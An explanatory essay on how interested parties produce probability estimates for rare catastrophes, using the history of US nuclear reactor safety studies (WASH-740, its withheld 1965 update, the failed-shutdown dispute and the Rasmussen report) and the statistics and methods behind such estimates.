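# The Credibility of Catastrophe Probability Estimates Made by Interested Parties

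## Why the probability of a rare catastrophe is hard to check

A catastrophe probability estimate is a figure for how likely a technology is to cause a disaster of a kind that has seldom or never happened. Governments use such figures when they regulate nuclear reactors, and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence now publish similar judgements about their own systems. The people who know enough to make the estimate usually work for an organisation that builds, promotes or regulates the technology and has a stake in the answer. This conflict of interest matters more for rare events than for common ones, because outsiders have almost no past cases against which to check the estimate.

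In 1978, a panel reporting to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial operation with the largest US reactors (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. In that time there had been no core melt, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. The official estimate, from the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The operating record was consistent with that estimate, but it would also have been consistent with a rate many times higher.

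### What a clean record can establish

Suppose every reactor has the same chance *p* of a core melt in any one year, and that what happens in one year has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without a melt is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck of one in twenty, so the highest value of *p* that the record leaves standing is the one that solves

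(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, and this is the 95% upper bound. For 300 reactor-years it comes to 3/300, or one in 100 a year. (A paper on small medical trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for 300 years works out at 0.99%.)

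The bound of one in 100 is only an upper limit. The true rate could be far lower, and the record provides very little evidence of how much lower. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of 300 years without a melt would be 98.5%. If it were one in 2,000, ten times higher, the chance would still be 86%, so nobody could tell from the record which of the two rates was correct. Lowering the bound to one in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 100 reactors running for six centuries.

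Experience from other settings is of limited help. Lewis and colleagues noted about 2,000 reactor-years in naval vessels but doubted that these applied to commercial plants. Counting all of them would lower the bound only to about one in 770. Medicine has the same problem with side effects that have not yet appeared in any trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A core melt is hard to miss, but when a technology's failures can go unnoticed, even the 3/*n* bound is too low.

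### Models and judgement

Any estimate below the bound has to come from a model or from somebody's judgement. Even where no reactor has melted down, pumps, valves and relays fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the failure rates of a system's parts into a probability for the whole. If a meltdown requires two safeguards to fail together, and each fails independently once in 100 demands, both will fail once in 10,000 demands. An analyst can derive very small probabilities from ordinary test data by multiplying in this way.

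The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that one in ten failures of the first safeguard is due to a fire that also destroys the second. The chance of losing both is then at least one in 1,000, ten times higher than if the failures were independent, though tests of each safeguard alone would give the same results. Common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards, are easy to leave out because they do not show up in data on single components.

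Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory for many years and did not oppose nuclear power, gave two reasons in *Science and Trans-Science* for distrusting very small calculated probabilities. First, if a reactor accident has a probability of one in ten million a year, measuring that rate directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Second, there is no proof that the analysts have thought of every way the plant could fail. He called such questions "trans-scientific", meaning that they are questions of fact and can be stated in scientific terms, but science has no practical way to answer them.

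Informed people disagree about how far below the limit of experience a good model can go. Lewis and colleagues were divided. Some of the panel concluded that unidentified accident sequences might multiply the 1975 figure by a small factor at most, since several hundred reactor-years had brought few signs of unforeseen trouble. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the chance of a meltdown was well below what experience had already shown. The 3/*n* arithmetic gives his doubt some support, because several hundred reactor-years without unforeseen trouble is what one would expect if such trouble came once in 2,000 reactor-years.

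A PRA also mixes frequencies with degrees of belief. A frequency is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities for them, such as failed starts per thousand attempts to start a pump, and anyone with the logbooks can recalculate it. A degree of belief is a person's confidence that something will happen, expressed as a number. If an engineer has no failures to count and estimates the chance of a steel vessel rupturing at one in a million, that estimate is a degree of belief, but it looks the same as a frequency in the PRA's table.

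Probabilities based on opinion can be accurate. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of horse racing, where the closing odds reflect only the opinions of handicappers and bettors but agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. But bettors see thousands of races and lose money when they are wrong, while reactor analysts had no comparable experience with core melts. The Lewis panel defended the 1975 reactor study on the grounds that it used opinion only for single steps in an accident, many of them familiar to the engineers, and never for the overall chance of a melt. The panel advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it, so the overall estimate also depends on whether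 the steps were combined correctly.

### Reading the number

If the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years is right, the 100 reactors that the NRC expected to be running by about 1980 would have a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year, and roughly a 1 in 7 chance of at least one over thirty years. All three figures describe the same danger, but most readers will find the first more reassuring than the last.

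The summary of the 1975 study stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. Such a comparison is no more reliable than the absolute estimate of reactor risk it uses. If that estimate is ten times too low, the comparison makes reactors look ten times safer than they are. Comparisons between accident sequences in a single model are more reliable, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change their ranking. Lewis and colleagues therefore wanted the NRC to make more use of the study's findings on which accidents mattered most, and warned against uncritical use of its absolute values.

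Analysts also have to choose which single number to report, because they usually have a range of values for the chance of a melt, some more plausible than others. For rare accidents the range is usually lopsided, with a long tail of high values. The median is the value with half the probability on either side of it, and the mean is the average, which the tail pulls upwards. If nine of ten equally credible experts put a risk at one in 100,000 and the tenth puts it at one in 100, the median is one in 100,000 but the mean is about one in 1,000. The mean is the figure to use for working out how many accidents to expect.

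An error band is the range in which the estimators say the true value probably lies. It often runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, leaving a one-in-twenty chance that the true value is below the band and the same chance that it is above. The 1975 study gave medians, with a band of a factor of five either way. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's central figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the band was too narrow. The width of the band affects the expected number of accidents. The table shows the effect of widening the band while keeping the median at one in 20,000. The calculation uses the log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that the study favoured, and treats the band as the middle 90%.

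| Factor either side of the median | Range per reactor-year | Mean per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 7,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 670 | about 1 in 2,400 |

An analyst who gets the median right but underestimates the uncertainty around it will understate the average risk. Lewis and colleagues reported that some readers of the 1975 study also mistook its medians for means, and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did.

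The band covers only the uncertainties that the analysts put into the calculation, so an accident they left out does not widen it. The *Perspectives and Uses* part of a later NRC study of five plants advised caution with any figure below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because the analysis had left out some kinds of accident.

### Interested parties

An interested party is a person or organization that stands to gain or lose from a risk estimate, whether it prefers a low figure or a high one. Examples include a reactor manufacturer and a government agency with a nuclear programme to defend. The choices behind such a party's estimate deserve a close look, because the party can change the figure greatly without stating anything false. The interest alone does not make the estimate wrong.

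An interested party can make a risk look smaller by choosing which harms to count. The 1975 comparison of reactor accidents with other disasters covered only deaths soon after the accident. A footnote disclosed this and gave the fair reason that comparable figures for later harm from the other disasters were not available. But leaving out later harm had a large effect. For a reactor accident with a chance of one in a million per year, the same summary predicted about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. It put the chance of ten or more early deaths at one in three million.

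The choice of model can matter even more. One calculation in the 1975 study estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail together. The chance of a single rod failing was about one in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, the chance of losing all three was one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred caused all three to fail, the chance was one in a million. The analysts multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", but judged the study as a whole a conscientious and honest effort. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could use the same freedom in choosing a method to reach it.

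Estimates of the chance that a reactor fails to shut down when something goes wrong suggest how widely figures can differ when they are hard to check. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, put the unreliability of shutdown systems at one in 1,000. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures for the failure between one in 100 and one in 10,000. General Electric's figure was many orders of magnitude lower than the others, though that alone does not prove that its commercial interest was the cause.

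The choice of inputs also leaves room for bias. The 1975 study examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an automatic pump trip in one of the two had cut the calculated chance of a meltdown from one type of accident by a factor of ten, and that many plants lacked one. An analyst who studies a well-equipped plant and extends the results will therefore get a reassuring figure even for plants without the same equipment.

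An interested party that has calculated a probability must still decide whether to publish it and how to word the summary. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld an unwelcome update of an earlier accident study. According to an NRC history of the 1975 study, its team used the summary to present very low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". The team described that uncertainty later in the report, but most readers don't read past the summary.

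Interested parties can also have reason to prefer a high estimate. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but seldom for excessive caution. Lewis and colleagues found that regulatory caution had influenced the 1975 study's choice of uncertain values throughout and raised its figures, which was one reason they could not say whether the final result was too high or too low. Critics of a technology have a stake in the estimate too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Safety Risks* (2019) describes the group's work as scientific analysis and policy development together with "tenacious citizen advocacy". An organisation that campaigns on a danger would find it awkward to report that the danger was small. Its arguments may still be correct, and readers should check them as they would the manufacturer's.

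Critics also tend to look for errors that make a risk seem too low. The 1975 analysts "smoothed" their results by increasing the probability of each category of radioactive release by a tenth of the probability of the categories next to it, which raised the estimated risk slightly. Lewis and colleagues called the step "plain wrong" and observed that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

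## The 1957 reactor accident study and its unpublished update

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) produced the United States government's first study of what a large reactor accident could do. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the agency both to help a private nuclear industry grow and to license the industry's reactors and protect the public from them. The Eisenhower administration wanted light regulation, and in 1955 the AEC's general manager told the commissioners that the agency should intrude on its licensees as little as possible. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 because its two duties conflicted (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

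### The damage study behind the Price-Anderson Act

Private companies were reluctant to build power reactors without insurance, and insurers had almost no accident record on which to base a price. Insurers could pool their money to cover about $60 million of damage at each plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry, but a bad accident might cost far more. Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson proposed that the government pay for up to $500 million of damage above the private coverage, and that the companies owe nothing beyond the combined sum.

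James Ramey suggested the $500 million as the midpoint between zero and a billion; it was not based on any accident analysis. Ramey was then staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. The AEC had wanted no ceiling, arguing that nobody could estimate the losses. In 1956 Anderson asked the AEC for a thorough study of reactor accidents, and it gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which a group of universities ran under contract to the AEC.

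In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published the laboratory's report as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its document number, WASH-740. The report found that a major accident could do great damage but had a small probability. The insurance bill made this unusual combination convenient for the AEC, because the large possible damage was an argument for government cover and the small probability was an argument for letting companies build the reactors at all.

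The 1957 study considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a major city. It assumed the reactor had run for 180 days, long enough for nearly the full stock of radioactive fission products to build up in the fuel, and estimated the harm from releases of different sizes in different weather. If the fission products escaped from the core but stayed inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, the study projected no injuries to the public and only the cost of an evacuation. If the gases, the iodine and 1% of the strontium escaped the containment, between 2 and 900 people would receive a lethal dose. In the worst case, half of all the fission products would escape, causing up to 3,400 deaths, up to 43,000 injuries and between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage, with no deaths at the low end of the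 range. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, adds that the contaminated area could reach 150,000 square miles.

The famous estimate of 3,400 deaths in WASH-740 assumes the largest release and the worst weather the study considered. WASH-740 generally used pessimistic values where the correct ones were uncertain, but it also warned that a worse combination of conditions could cause even more damage.

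The $7 billion was more than twelve times what the insurers and the government together would pay under the bill. Chet Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent, stressed this gap. He had already pointed out that hard-headed insurance companies were refusing to cover reactors in full. But General Electric had told the committee it would stop work on a reactor at Dresden, Illinois, if the bill failed. The House passed the bill on a voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it as the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957.

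### A probability by poll

The Brookhaven team had no good way to estimate how likely a reactor accident was. Reactors had not run long enough to give a useful accident rate, and nobody had the figures for individual failures needed to calculate one. The team therefore asked experts, some of whom refused to answer in numbers. According to Bartel, they feared that giving any number would support the idea that the probability could be determined.

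Those who did answer estimated annual probabilities per reactor. They put serious core damage with no release from the reactor vessel at between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and a release from the vessel that the containment held at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Their estimates for a major release to the outside, which could kill thousands, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The authors warned that the numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact" and that nobody knew, or would ever know, exactly how low the probability was. Wellock shortens the last range to about one in a million, but the highest estimate was ten times that figure and the lowest was a thousandth of it.

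These answers depend on the containment being very reliable. The experts' most pessimistic figures imply that it would fail in about one in 100 of the accidents that tested it, and their most optimistic figures imply one in 100,000. Such small fractions are reasonable only if an accident inside the building leaves it intact. In 1966, as Wellock recounts, experts reviewing designs for much larger reactors recognised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment too.

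To make the risk easier to grasp, the 1957 study took the highest figure in the poll, one in 100,000, and assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths in each accident. That gives an average of three deaths a year nationally, or one chance in 50 million for each person, which the study compared with the one chance in 5,000 of dying in a car accident. The study deserves credit for using the pessimistic end of the range, but the range showed only how far a few experts willing to give estimates disagreed. The average also hides the fact that the deaths would occur 3,000 at a time, about once in a thousand years.

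The insurers had to risk money on the same question. They quoted a yearly premium of $250,000 for the Dresden plant. If that bought the full private cover of roughly $60 million, the premium was about 1/240 of the sum insured. It also had to pay for small claims and expenses, and the insurers promised to return a large part of it after ten years if losses stayed low, so the fraction was not their estimate of the chance of a disaster. Insurers also gain by charging too much. Even so, they were far from pricing the risk at one in 100,000.

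Within five years, the poll's finding had become an assumption in reactor siting. In *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) set out for the AEC how far reactors should stand from towns. They quoted the Brookhaven passage in which some experts declined to give numbers but all agreed that the probability was "exceedingly low". They listed among their fundamental assumptions that experts agreed on this and that experience, "though limited", confirmed it. A few years of operation could not confirm so low a probability. However, they did not rely on the low probability alone, and calculated their distances as if a serious accident had happened.

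### The update of 1964 and 1965

Once the insurance law had passed, the AEC had little use for a large damage figure. WASH-740 became popular with opponents of nuclear power, and Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the agency, called it an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 the Joint Committee asked Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, whether it was time to revise the study. Bartel reports that Pittman advised against hoping for a better result, because the methods and data would be the same and the reactors were now larger, so the consequences might well come out worse. Two months later a member of the committee argued that new containment buildings and safety systems would produce a favourable answer, and the update went ahead.

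That argument confused the chance of an accident with its size. The worst case in WASH-740 assumes that the cooling and the containment have both failed. Better safeguards make such a failure less likely but do not reduce the number of people it would kill. A larger reactor can greatly increase that number because it holds more fission products. Brookhaven's new worst case was about 45,000 deaths, thirteen times the old one. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the other totals as 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in property damage.

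Only a low probability could now make the result look tolerable, and the AEC tried two ways of getting one. The first was to hire a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to work from the operating record. The contractor could conclude only that major accidents would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years. Like the 3/*n* bound, this is an upper limit, and it was as high as one in 500 because the record covered so few years, whatever the true rate was.

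The other attempt, which Wellock calls "quasi-quantitative", combined judgement, failure data and block diagrams of reactor systems. It produced probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-16 a year (one in 100 million to one in 10,000 trillion). Bartel attributes these figures, too, to the contractor, but Wellock's later account treats the two attempts as separate. At the time, people in the industry were looking ahead to a national fleet of 1,000 reactors. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a fleet of that size, with the 1957 poll for comparison.

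| Estimate of a major accident | Chance per reactor-year | Expected among 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's upper limit | 1 in 500 | 2 every year |
| 1957 poll, highest answer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 years |
| 1957 poll, lowest answer | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million years |
| Block-diagram method, highest figure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Block-diagram method, lowest figure | 1 in 10,000 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion years |

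The contractor's result and the block-diagram result do not strictly contradict each other, because the contractor had only a clean record to go on, and a true rate of one in 100 million would also have produced one. But the two results differ by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC had nothing that could narrow the gap. The regulatory staff judged the low figures useless. At the highest of them, a single reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs would have had perhaps one accident, and at the lowest, it would have to run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe to have one. According to Bartel, the AEC understood that much of the error came from common-cause accidents, which the analysts did not know how to estimate.

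### Unpublished but not secret

The AEC did not publish the update. Bartel attributes this to flaws in the work and the likely effect on public relations. The work was flawed, but mostly in its probabilities. The estimate of 45,000 deaths came from much the same methods as WASH-740, which the AEC had published without hesitation when it wanted an insurance law. Public relations therefore better explains why the AEC withheld that estimate.

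The agency's own staff rejected a set of official-looking numbers that made reactors appear almost perfectly safe. This counts in the agency's favour, because an agency willing to use any reassuring figure would have used those. But publishing them would probably have meant publishing the estimated death toll too, so the agency gave up little by rejecting them.

The update "was not secret", as Wellock writes, but only in a narrow sense. The AEC told the Joint Committee that the consequences had grown with the size of the plants, and opponents of nuclear power knew enough about the update to ask for it. The AEC refused to give it to them, and after 1970 it also refused Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska who was already criticizing its nuclear weapons tests in the Aleutian Islands. It promised Gravel an entirely new study instead, and that promise led to the Rasmussen reactor safety study of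 1972 to 1975. Meanwhile, the only official worst-case estimate the public could read was still 3,400 deaths.

Nuclear Monitor calls this an eight-year cover-up and says that an information request from the Union of Concerned Scientists ended it in 1973. According to Wellock, the decisive pressure came from Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, who threatened to sue for the document until the AEC's leaders concluded that they had no choice but to release it. Ramey, by then a commissioner, resisted to the end. The two accounts may well describe the same campaign, and in both the AEC released the update under pressure. "Cover-up" is a fair description of the AEC's refusal to give the figures to anyone who asked, including a senator, but it is too strong if it means that the agency hid the existence of the work.

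### The dispute over failed shutdowns

While the update remained unpublished, the AEC's staff and the reactor manufacturers were arguing over another small probability, the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail. When something disturbs a running reactor, such as the loss of its feedwater supply, control rods should move into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A typical plant had about one such disturbance a year. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety, estimated that the shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 times it was needed. If the country had 1,000 reactors, that would mean about one failure a year.

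Epler's figure allowed for common-cause failures, such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. The AEC's staff used the same figure, while General Electric estimated one in 400 trillion (2.4 × 10^-15). If General Electric was right, 1,000 reactors would have one failed shutdown in roughly 400 billion years, thirty times the age of the universe. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

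Treating failures as independent easily produces such a number. If five devices each fail once in 1,000 attempts, the calculated probability that all five fail together is 10^-15. But if a shared defect disables all five once in 10,000 attempts, the probability is about one in 10,000, and adding a sixth or seventh device of the same type will not lower it. General Electric had reason to be wary of such calculations. In 1953 its statisticians tried to estimate the probability of a disaster at the Hanford weapons reactors, which the company ran for the government. Eight months later, Bartel reports, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, partly because it had trouble imagining every way the reactors could fail.

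A good deal of money depended on which figure the regulator believed. During the dispute the staff wrote down, for the first time, an informal goal of one major accident in a million reactor-years, with no single type of accident contributing more than one in 10 million. The staff estimated that failed shutdowns exceeded that limit by a factor of 10,000, so the manufacturers would have to change their designs. General Electric's estimate was 40 million times below the limit, which would require no changes. All four American reactor manufacturers maintained that the event was not credible. Operating experience could not settle whether a plant met that limit, since by the 3/*n* rule that would take 30 million reactor-years without a failure.

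Experience could, however, reveal a very bad estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) drew on nearly 700 reactor-years that included one potential shutdown failure. The staff now put the chance of failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per attempt, which implied that their earlier figure had been 10 to 100 times too high. Regulators' caution may have contributed to that overestimate. General Electric's figure was far less accurate. If it had been correct, and each reactor had needed one emergency shutdown a year, the chance of at least one failure in 700 reactor-years would have been about two in a trillion.

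More failures followed. *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (Lochbaum, 2015), a critical account written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes one in June 1980 at Browns Ferry in Alabama, a plant General Electric had designed. When operators pressed the buttons to shut the reactor down for planned work, 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go fully in. Inserting them all took four attempts over about fifteen minutes. The rods on one side of the core emptied their water into a shared pipe, which was probably already partly full. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey because poor maintenance had left its circuit breakers unable to open, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

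Neither plant suffered the full accident that General Electric had called almost impossible. Browns Ferry was already shutting down, and at Salem the manual controls worked. But in both cases one cause had disabled equipment whose failures would have been assumed independent if their probabilities had simply been multiplied. The NRC adopted a rule on failed shutdowns in June 1984, fifteen years after Epler's estimate.

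## The Rasmussen reactor safety study, 1972 to 1975

The study that the AEC promised Senator Gravel became the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. It is usually called WASH-1400, its document number, or the Rasmussen report, after its director Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. The AEC had originally planned something much smaller. Wellock writes that in early 1971 it set aside about $200,000 and a few staff members, but the regulatory staff were overloaded with licence applications and made no progress.

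### Who wanted the study, and why

Outside pressure revived the project. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental impact statements. The agency had been leaving out the worst accidents because it judged their probability, about one in 100 million, too low to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted better evidence for that claim than the AEC's own judgement. Meanwhile, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was losing its monopoly over nuclear policy to other congressional committees. Saul Levine, an AEC engineer on loan to the committee, suggested that it regain the initiative by asking for a study of accident probabilities and consequences.

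People inside the AEC wanted different things from the study. Wellock reconstructs their argument from a notebook kept by Thomas Murley, a staff member assigned to help Rasmussen. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury WASH-740", the 1957 damage study. The chairman, James Schlesinger, expected it to show that reactor designs were far more cautious than necessary. Levine, who became the study's staff director, wanted a tool that regulators could use to settle problems such as the dispute over failed shutdowns.

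Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had called General Electric's figures fake, recruited Rasmussen in March 1972 but had doubts. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wrote. Rasmussen warned him that the results would lack precision.

Commissioner James Ramey feared a repeat of the 1965 update, so he did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until Rasmussen had convincing probabilities. The other commissioners at first agreed to restrict that part of the work. At a meeting in January 1973, Ramey joked that he would be against the study if it showed the loss of a single life. He also saw the study's value for public relations, and added a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts before anyone had calculated the reactor risk.

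### Approval on a rough estimate

At the end of May 1973, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a preliminary estimate of one in a million a year for a core melt with serious health effects, and one in 10 billion for the worst case, 1,400 early deaths. He had done little fault-tree work by then and had relied on estimates of how often a reactor's steel pressure vessel would rupture. Wellock calls the result "more judgment than method". It satisfied Ramey, who dropped his objection, and Murley recorded the outcome as "OK to go ahead!"

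The commissioners thus approved the full study after seeing an answer they liked. They had another reason to hurry, because they would soon have to release the 1965 update. That September, almost a year before the draft was ready, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that the WASH-740 calculations were "far from reality" and that he expected his own report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC was also adding a sentence to its environmental statements saying that the study would deal with the probability of the worst accidents.

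Formally, the study group was independent. Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, and according to the final report the group took no direction from the AEC beyond its general charter. The study took three years and cost about $4 million, and only about ten of the roughly 60 people who worked on it were AEC employees. But the AEC paid for the work, housed most of it at its headquarters and supplied the staff director. Ramey had also been involved in staff assignments until the meeting in May.

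### How the method works

The study combined two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts from a single failure and follows what may happen next, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. The simplified example in the NRC report begins with a large break in the pipes that carry a reactor's cooling water. The outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the plant can remove radioactivity from the air inside the containment, and whether the containment holds. Four branchings give 16 paths, but about half are impossible. Without electric power, none of the other systems can run, so the path does not branch further.

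The analysts had to assign a probability to each branch. Complete safety systems seldom fail, so most had no failure record, and for these the analysts used fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that cause it. For example, the outcome "no electric power for the safety systems" can result from losing either the alternating current that runs the pumps or the direct current that runs the controls for switching it on. The probability of the outcome is therefore roughly the sum of the probabilities of the two losses. If each is one in 1,000, the chance of losing power is about one in 500.

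At the next step down, the probabilities multiply instead, because the plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail. If the grid is down one time in 100, and the diesels then fail one time in ten, the plant loses alternating current one time in 1,000. The analysts continued downwards until they reached things with known failure rates, such as valves, relays and maintenance mistakes.

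The analyst then puts the results back into the event tree and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The table shows this calculation for a large pipe break. The study put the chance of such a break at one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the other figures are illustrative: power fails once in 500 demands, emergency cooling once in 100, and the sprays that remove radioactivity once in 100. The calculation leaves out the chance that a system works because it is so close to 1.

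| After the pipe break | Calculation | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling work, no core melt | 1/10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Cooling fails, sprays work, core melts | 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Cooling and sprays fail separately, core melts | 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Power fails and takes both with it, core melts | 1/10,000 × 1/500 | 1 in 5 million |

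Adding the three paths that end in a melt gives about one in 830,000. The last two rows both leave the plant with neither cooling nor sprays, but the last is 20 times more likely because it needs only one failure after the break. The analysts spent much of their effort looking for such common causes, and found one in the flywheel on a main coolant pump. If the flywheel broke up, a fragment could disable the emergency cooling just when a broken pipe had made it necessary. With that included, the study's own figure for a core melt after a large break was about one in 330,000.

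The study's analysts examined two plants in detail, one of which was Surry, in Virginia. One accident sequence there shows how they calculated their probabilities. Operating records suggested that such a plant would lose outside power about once in five years. The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators would then fail about 1.5 times in 10,000, and the outside power would stay off for more than about an hour one time in five. Multiplying these three figures gives one core melt in about 170,000 reactor-years. The backup system's failure probability would have been almost four times lower with outside power available, partly because Surry's two reactors shared a spare diesel generator that could serve only one of them at a time.

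A few hundred reactor-years of operation had produced too few failures to estimate most of the failure rates. The analysts therefore used records from coal and oil power stations and chemical works, and raised the rates to account for the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. They gave most rates a range whose top was 10 or 100 times its bottom. A computer then picked a random value from each range, calculated the result and repeated this many times. The spread of results became the error band.

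The study group acknowledged that earlier calculations of this kind had given estimates far below the failure rates seen in practice. It reported that its own estimates for complete systems closely matched the record wherever one existed. That agreement is good evidence for the component data and the method of combining them, but weaker evidence for the estimated chance of a core melt, because only systems that fail fairly often have a record.

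The analysts estimated casualties by sorting about 1,000 core melt paths into a handful of release sizes and combining these with weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 combinations. They assumed that people up to about 25 miles downwind would evacuate.

### More meltdowns, fewer deaths

The draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, which the final report changed to one in 20,000, an average for two kinds of reactor. Adding up the release categories gives about one in 17,000 for the pressurised-water type, represented by Surry, and about one in 34,000 for the boiling-water type, represented by Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. There were about twice as many pressurised-water reactors. None of these differences matters much given an error band of a factor of five.

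Regulators had built their safety requirements around the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, and the industry had designed its reactors for that accident. The study found that at Surry, a pipe break between half an inch and two inches across contributed most to the estimated probability of a core melt.

| Starting failure at Surry | Chance of the failure per reactor-year | Chance of a resulting core melt |
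|---|---|---|
| Pipe break over 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Pipe break of 2 to 6 inches | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Pipe break of ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Valves between high- and low-pressure pipes | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

Small breaks were ten times more common than large ones, and the emergency cooling meant for them was hardly more reliable. Human error also contributed. Some time after a large break, operators have to realign the emergency cooling to recirculate water, and the chance of failure at that point depended largely on whether they did it correctly. The probability of vessel rupture, on which Rasmussen had based his estimate in May 1973, would have had to be at least 100 times higher to affect the total.

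The valves in the fourth row were the kind of discovery Levine had hoped for. Two valves in series kept the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of an emergency cooling system built for 600. If one stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the second then failed, the water would burst the weaker pipes outside the containment. The accident would drain the reactor, disable part of the emergency cooling and open a path to the outside air, all at once. It dominated the risk of large releases at Surry. The analysts calculated that testing the valves every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely. The advice to test monthly holds even if the figure of one in 250,000 is badly wrong.

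Rasmussen and Levine had not expected such a high chance of a meltdown. Nuclear engineers commonly called a meltdown a one-in-a-million event, and Wellock writes that the commissioners let the study proceed comfortably believing it would confirm this. The new figure was 50 to 60 times higher. It was also awkward for the AEC, whose environmental statements had dismissed the worst accidents as one-in-100-million events. The final report put even an accident with 100 or more early deaths at one in 10 million, ten times as likely.

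Wellock describes Rasmussen's early estimate of one in a million as far off. It was far off for core melts in general, but strictly it covered only melts with serious effects on health, and it holds up better for those. The finished study put the chance of ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million, which is lower than his estimate. He had missed the large number of melts that would kill nobody outside the plant.

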